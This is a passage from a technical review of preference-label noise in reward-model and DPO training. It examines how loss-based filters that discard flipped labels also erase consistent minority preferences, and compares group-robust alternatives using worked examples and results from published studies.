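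A second annotation adds evidence that does not come from a model. Luo and colleagues proved their limit on finding flipped labels for the case where each comparison has one annotation. Suppose 100 high-loss pairs consist of 40 clear-cut pairs with flipped labels, 30 correctly labeled pairs beyond the model's ability and 30 close pairs. Suppose also that annotators err 10% of the time on the first two groups and split evenly on the close pairs.

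| Rule for discarding | Flipped pairs discarded | Correct pairs beyond the model's ability discarded | Close pairs discarded | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High loss alone | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| One new annotator disagrees with the label | 36 | 3 | 15 | 67% |
| Two new annotators both disagree | 32 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 81% |

Nearly all the remaining mistakes are close pairs, and losing them does little harm. On preference data, the abstract of *PLC-DPO* cites an analysis of human disagreement as evidence that the method distinguishes flipped pairs from pairs with only a weak preference. Re-annotating 400 of the hardest pairs in a dataset would be enough to estimate the share of their labels that people dispute, with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points.

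New annotators help less when they share the original annotators' biases. If 60% of annotators favour a long wrong answer over a short right one, a new annotator will usually contradict the correct label. Checking the facts or giving annotators a reference answer would be more useful for these pairs than collecting more opinions.

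## Minority views that look like labelling errors

Adding more annotators cannot settle a pair that has no single right answer. For example, a language model asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift may write 356 words on the factors to consider, or 53 words saying that it depends on personal preference. In a contested pair like this one, competent annotators disagree because people want different answers, and neither label is a mistake.

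When annotators' preferences differ on a pair, a model trained on their pooled labels learns the majority's choice. The minority's labels then contradict the model's predictions and so have a high loss, as flipped labels do. A method that discards, down-weights or reverses high-loss labels will therefore treat the minority's labels the same way.

Some researchers count these labels as noise from the start. *CleanRM* (2026), a paper on training reward models with a few clean labels, contrasts a pair in which one answer clearly breaks the instructions with a pair on which people's values differ. In the second pair, annotators who value emotional validation may prefer one answer even when the "true preference" favours the other, and the paper treats their labels as deviations from the truth. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that preference labels are subjective, but they too class the extra disagreement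 on ambiguous prompts as noise.

### What a loss filter does to a split question

Suppose two groups of annotators, one four times as large as the other, label 1,000 pairs once each. On 900 pairs everyone agrees about the better answer, but 10% of the labels are flipped. The other 100 pairs are contested. The larger group prefers brief answers to these prompts and supplies 80 of the labels, while the smaller group prefers detailed answers and supplies 20. A well-fitted model that cannot see who wrote each label gives these losses:

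| Label | Number | Probability under the model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, on a clear pair | 90 | 10% | 2.30 |
| Minority, on a contested pair | 20 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Majority, on a contested pair | 80 | 80% | 0.22 |
| Correct, on a clear pair | 810 | 90% | 0.11 |

Dropping the 110 pairs with the highest losses removes every flipped label and every minority label. The 80 labels left on the contested question all favour brief answers, so the question now looks unanimous. Dropping 200 pairs, the 20% that ROPO recommends, removes all 100 contested pairs and ten correct clear ones, which leaves no data on the contested question. Reversing the 110 labels with the highest losses, instead of dropping them, also makes the question look unanimous, with all 100 labels on the majority's side.

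The 110-pair filter would score excellently on an injected-flip test. If the 90 flips were the injected ones, detection would be 100%, precision 82% and swamping 2%. Because the swamping rate is an average over all the unflipped labels, it doesn't show that the filter removes all of one group's labels on the contested question and none of the other group's.

A filter that dropped only 90 pairs would keep the minority labels here, because the flipped labels have the highest losses. But if the minority were smaller, with 95 of the 100 contested labels favouring brief answers, the other five would each have a loss of 3.00, and the filter would drop them before any flipped label.

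Loss functions that keep every pair can have a similar effect. On the 80–20 question, minimizing the DPO loss gives the majority's answer 80%, minimizing the sigmoid loss gives it 100%, and minimizing ROPO's mixture with α = 14 gives it 98%. Liang and colleagues hoped the DPO term might protect minorities, but even before the filter runs, the mixture leaves the minority's answer with 2%, down from 20%.

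### How much disagreement is real

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people labelled each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as divergent if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs that drew only ties or slight preferences. Divergent pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator strongly preferred one answer and at least one strongly preferred the other.

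These shares do not by themselves show that the disagreement is genuine. If every pair had one right answer and each of four annotators erred independently 12% of the time, they would disagree on about 40% of the pairs.

Better evidence comes from reading the pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted a sample of the disagreements by cause, allowing several causes per pair. These were the most common:

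| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, and that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influence more than 75% of them. Only the last row clearly suggests annotator mistakes, since someone may have missed the error. Even there, two people who both noticed it could disagree about how much it matters.

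The length row shows that verbosity bias does not explain every preference for a longer answer. Preferring a long wrong answer to a short right one is a mistake, but the preferred length on the necklace question is a matter of taste. A method that learned to distrust every label for the longer answer would correct such mistakes but also distort preferences that reflect taste.

The sorting is limited evidence. Three of the researchers judged the causes themselves, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A plausible reason for a label also does not prove that the annotator would choose the same way again, and people's scores for similar prompts often vary widely. Showing that a split reflects a stable minority view would require evidence that the same people take the same side on similar questions, which counts of disagreement on single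 pairs cannot provide.

### Contested pairs rarely look uncertain to a model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one answer almost as firmly when people disagree as when they agree. In one model trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels, the average reward gap was 1.57 points for pairs with high agreement and 1.34 for pairs with strong preferences on both sides. A filter therefore can't rely on near-zero margins to recognise contested pairs and leave them alone.

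They also tested whether small reward gaps identify the pairs with strong disagreement. For the models they trained, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority vote did not help.

This is a problem for *PLC-DPO*, which gives a pair more weight in its tie state when the standardized margin is small. Its developers took a model trained on UltraFeedback and computed the average tie weight on MultiPref:

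| MultiPref pairs | Number | Average tie weight |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Annotators divided | 4,774 | 0.090 |
| Most annotators chose a tie | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The trend is in the right direction and, with thousands of pairs, too consistent to be chance, but the tie weight rises by less than one percentage point from unanimous to divided pairs. (The paper reports this change as −1.6%, which contradicts its own averages.) On divided pairs, about 91% of the weight still goes to keeping or reversing the label.

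In another test, the developers replaced 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two answers had equal scores. The tie weight was slightly higher on these pairs than on the others (0.094 against 0.084), but the difference in flip weight was larger (0.194 against 0.127). PLC-DPO's lead over DPO still grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points as the share of equal-score pairs in training rose from zero to 30%, perhaps because the weights for keeping and reversing a label partly cancel.

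### Whose labels the filters remove

A literature search found no study that measures whose labels a loss-based filter removes. Such a study would need a dataset that identifies its annotators, so that it could compare discard rates between groups.

The closest evidence comes from reward models trained on pooled labels. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, had GPT-4 play the part of users from two groups with different preferences. They trained a single reward model on mixtures of the two groups and measured its accuracy on each:

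| Majority to minority users | Accuracy on majority labels | Accuracy on minority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When majority labels outnumber minority labels 10:1, the model's predictions disagree with 58% of the minority's labels and 28% of the majority's. Filtering out every such label at these rates would reduce the minority's share of the data from 9.1% to 5.5%. This estimate is rough because the rates come from test data, and a model's predictions disagree with fewer of the labels it was trained on. The labels also come from GPT-4 playing two fixed roles, which is probably more consistent than two real groups of people.

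Chakraborty and colleagues prove a related result, which they call the impossibility of aligning one reward model with diverse preferences. A reward function fitted to pooled labels must differ from a group's own reward function by a minimum amount that grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

Some datasets exclude contested pairs before training. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, about 2,000 of the 12,000. HelpSteer2 and MultiPref also published only combined labels until Zhang, Wang and colleagues released each annotator's labels.

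Yeh and Li point out that a majority vote among several reward models tends to remove pairs that draw mixed votes. Their example is pairs whose answers suggest harmful behaviour, which are worth removing. But if the models split over a contested pair as people do, the same rule would remove that pair too.

A filter can also shape the test data. *RLTHF* (2025), a paper on directing human annotation to the samples that need it most, trained a reward model on all the original labels of HH-RLHF and TL;DR. It then reversed the labels that the model contradicted (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR) and used the result as the ground truth for every experiment. Training DPO on the reversed labels improved results, which the paper takes as a sign that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced. That may be true on average, but any minority view that the reward model contradicted now counts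 as an error, so no experiment scored against these labels could detect that the view had been lost.

In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present Adaptive-DPO, which is designed to reduce the influence of minority labels when training models that generate images. They distinguish annotation errors from "valid but niche preferences" but count both as minority samples. One of their examples is a pair of pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. The dataset's label favours the right picture, as did seven of the 25 people they asked, while the other 18 preferred the left.

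Adaptive-DPO multiplies a pair's loss by 1/(1 + ku), where k is a constant and u = c · s. Here c measures how strongly the model contradicts the label, averaged over the current model and a running average of its earlier versions, and s is the variance of the margin across these versions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues call c "intra-annotator confidence" and s "inter-annotator stability", but the "annotators" are versions of the model, so the score uses no information about the people who wrote the labels.

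To check the score, they flipped 20% of the labels at random and found that the share of flipped labels rose with u. They acknowledge that real minority labels are not spread at random, so this check cannot show how the method treats a group with consistent tastes.

### Raising the weight of high-loss groups

Researchers who want a model to work for every group recommend the opposite treatment of high loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, train the model π to minimise the average loss of whichever group g currently has the highest:

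min over π of [ max over g of L_DPO(π, D_g) ]

Here D_g is the set of pairs that group g labelled. Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A training step has three parts:

1. Draw a pair and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by an exponential function of that loss, with an adjustment that keeps small groups from losing out, and rescale all the weights.
3. Update the model, with the pair's gradient scaled by its group's new weight.

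A group whose loss stays high therefore gains influence over the model.

The method also adds the group's name or description to the prompt, which may matter more than the weights. The model can then give one group brief answers and the other detailed ones, so the two sets of labels no longer conflict.

Ramesh and colleagues tested their approach on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, and a version of the approach based on IPO's loss. For the worst-served country, loss was lower and accuracy higher than with ordinary IPO. However, the preferred answer for each country was the one most of its respondents had chosen, so the training data left out minority views within each country.

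Chakraborty and colleagues apply the same max-min principle to reinforcement learning. They train one reward model per group, and each training step improves the language model's reward for the group it currently serves worst. In a test with GPT-2, 80% of the labels favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min method produced positive, short ones. The two preferences are compatible, so this test does not show what happens when groups want opposite things. If one group wants brief answers and the other detailed ones, a max-min model without information about the user can only compromise.

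They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on three pairs of simulated groups. Judged by the minority's preferences, the max-min model beat the base model in 56% to 60% of comparisons, while models trained with a single reward on a 10:1 mixture did so in 45% to 46%. This seems to give the max-min method an unfair advantage, because the groups' reward models apparently came from an even mixture of users. When the single reward was also trained on an even mixture, the max-min model's lead for the same groups was only 2 to 8 points, with 50 test prompts.

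Giving a group more weight does harm if its loss is high because its labels are poor. Suppose everyone in two groups has clear preferences, but 10% of the first group's labels are flipped and 40% of the second's. No model can get its average loss on new labels below 0.33 for the first group or 0.67 for the second. The max-min objective depends only on the higher of the two losses, so it gives no reason to bring the first group's below 0.67, which is barely better than the 0.69 of guessing. Ramesh and colleagues do not include flipped labels in their main experiments, but they acknowledge that the objective can lower average performance and that it offers little when groups are of similar size and equally hard to learn.

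Discarding high-loss labels is therefore better when each pair has one right answer and the errors are individual slips, whereas raising a group's weight is better when its labels are consistent with one another and its loss is high because other groups outnumber it. To find out which case applies, one can train a separate model on some of the group's labels and test it on the rest. If the model predicts those labels well, the group's choices follow a pattern, which is a reason to keep the labels on questions of taste but may only reflect a shared bias on factual questions.

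### What it costs to keep the minority's labels

The strongest argument for ignoring the minority is that a language model has to give some answer, and the majority's choice satisfies the most people. In the 1,000-pair example, a model that always answers briefly satisfies 80% of users. One that randomly reproduces the 80–20 split satisfies only 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), because it often gives people the answer the other group wanted. So keeping the 20 minority labels is not enough to serve the minority.

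The unfiltered labels show that people disagree. A developer who knows this can train the model to ask what the user wants, to cover both options, or to follow hints in the prompt. Nothing in the filtered data would lead a developer to do any of these things.

Such training may appear to fail the usual tests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that a language-model judge picked a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's divergent pairs, about as often as on pairs with high agreement (73.1%). Among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a public set of test questions, they also found six cases where the prompt was unclear and one model asked for clarification. The judge marked that model down in five of them.

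Collecting several labels per pair is the most obvious remedy, but on a fixed budget, four labels per pair means a quarter as many pairs. A split vote also does not show that a pair is contested. If four annotators label each of the 1,000 pairs, they will disagree on about 59 of the 100 contested pairs and about 310 of the 900 clear pairs, where each annotator errs 10% of the time. Annotator error therefore accounts for about five in six of the split votes.

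Having a new annotator check high-loss labels works well against flips but has the same weakness. The new annotator contradicts 90% of flipped labels and 80% of minority labels.

Multiple labels are more useful for training a model that represents disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used all the annotators' labels to train reward models that predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. These models identified pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65, and predicted preferences about as accurately as standard reward models. A developer could train such a model on a part of the data with several labels per pair and use it to mark likely contested pairs in the rest, but with an AUROC this low it would miss many of them.

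Recording who gave each label provides more direct evidence, because random slips are spread over all annotators while a minority view recurs among the same people. Chakraborty and colleagues use these records to find groups without defining them in advance. They assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts that person's labels, retrain each reward model on its own annotators, and repeat. This sorted every simulated user correctly within four rounds. The method needs many labels per person, someone has to choose how many groups to look for, and keeping records of people's opinions raises privacy concerns.

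The same information can also disadvantage a minority. Under RE-PO, an annotator who often sides with a minority will appear less reliable and lose influence on every pair, including those on which everyone agrees.

Training a separate model for each group avoids a compromise, but it divides the data. The smaller group in the example has only 200 labels, 20 of them on the disputed question. Someone also has to decide which model each user gets, and group membership is a poor guide to what a person wants. A setting that lets users choose between brief and detailed answers avoids having to guess, at least for differences that are easy to describe.

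It takes less work to audit the filter by comparing the share of labels it removes from each group. In the example, the smaller group wrote 18 of the flipped labels and all 20 minority labels, so the 110-pair filter removes 38 of its 200 labels, or 19%. The larger group loses 72 of 800, or 9%. A gap like this may mean that the filter is removing opinions, but it may also mean that one group makes more mistakes. Asking other members of the same group to relabel a sample of the removed pairs would help to distinguish the two. In the example, they would reject nearly all of the flipped labels and confirm nearly all of the minority ones.
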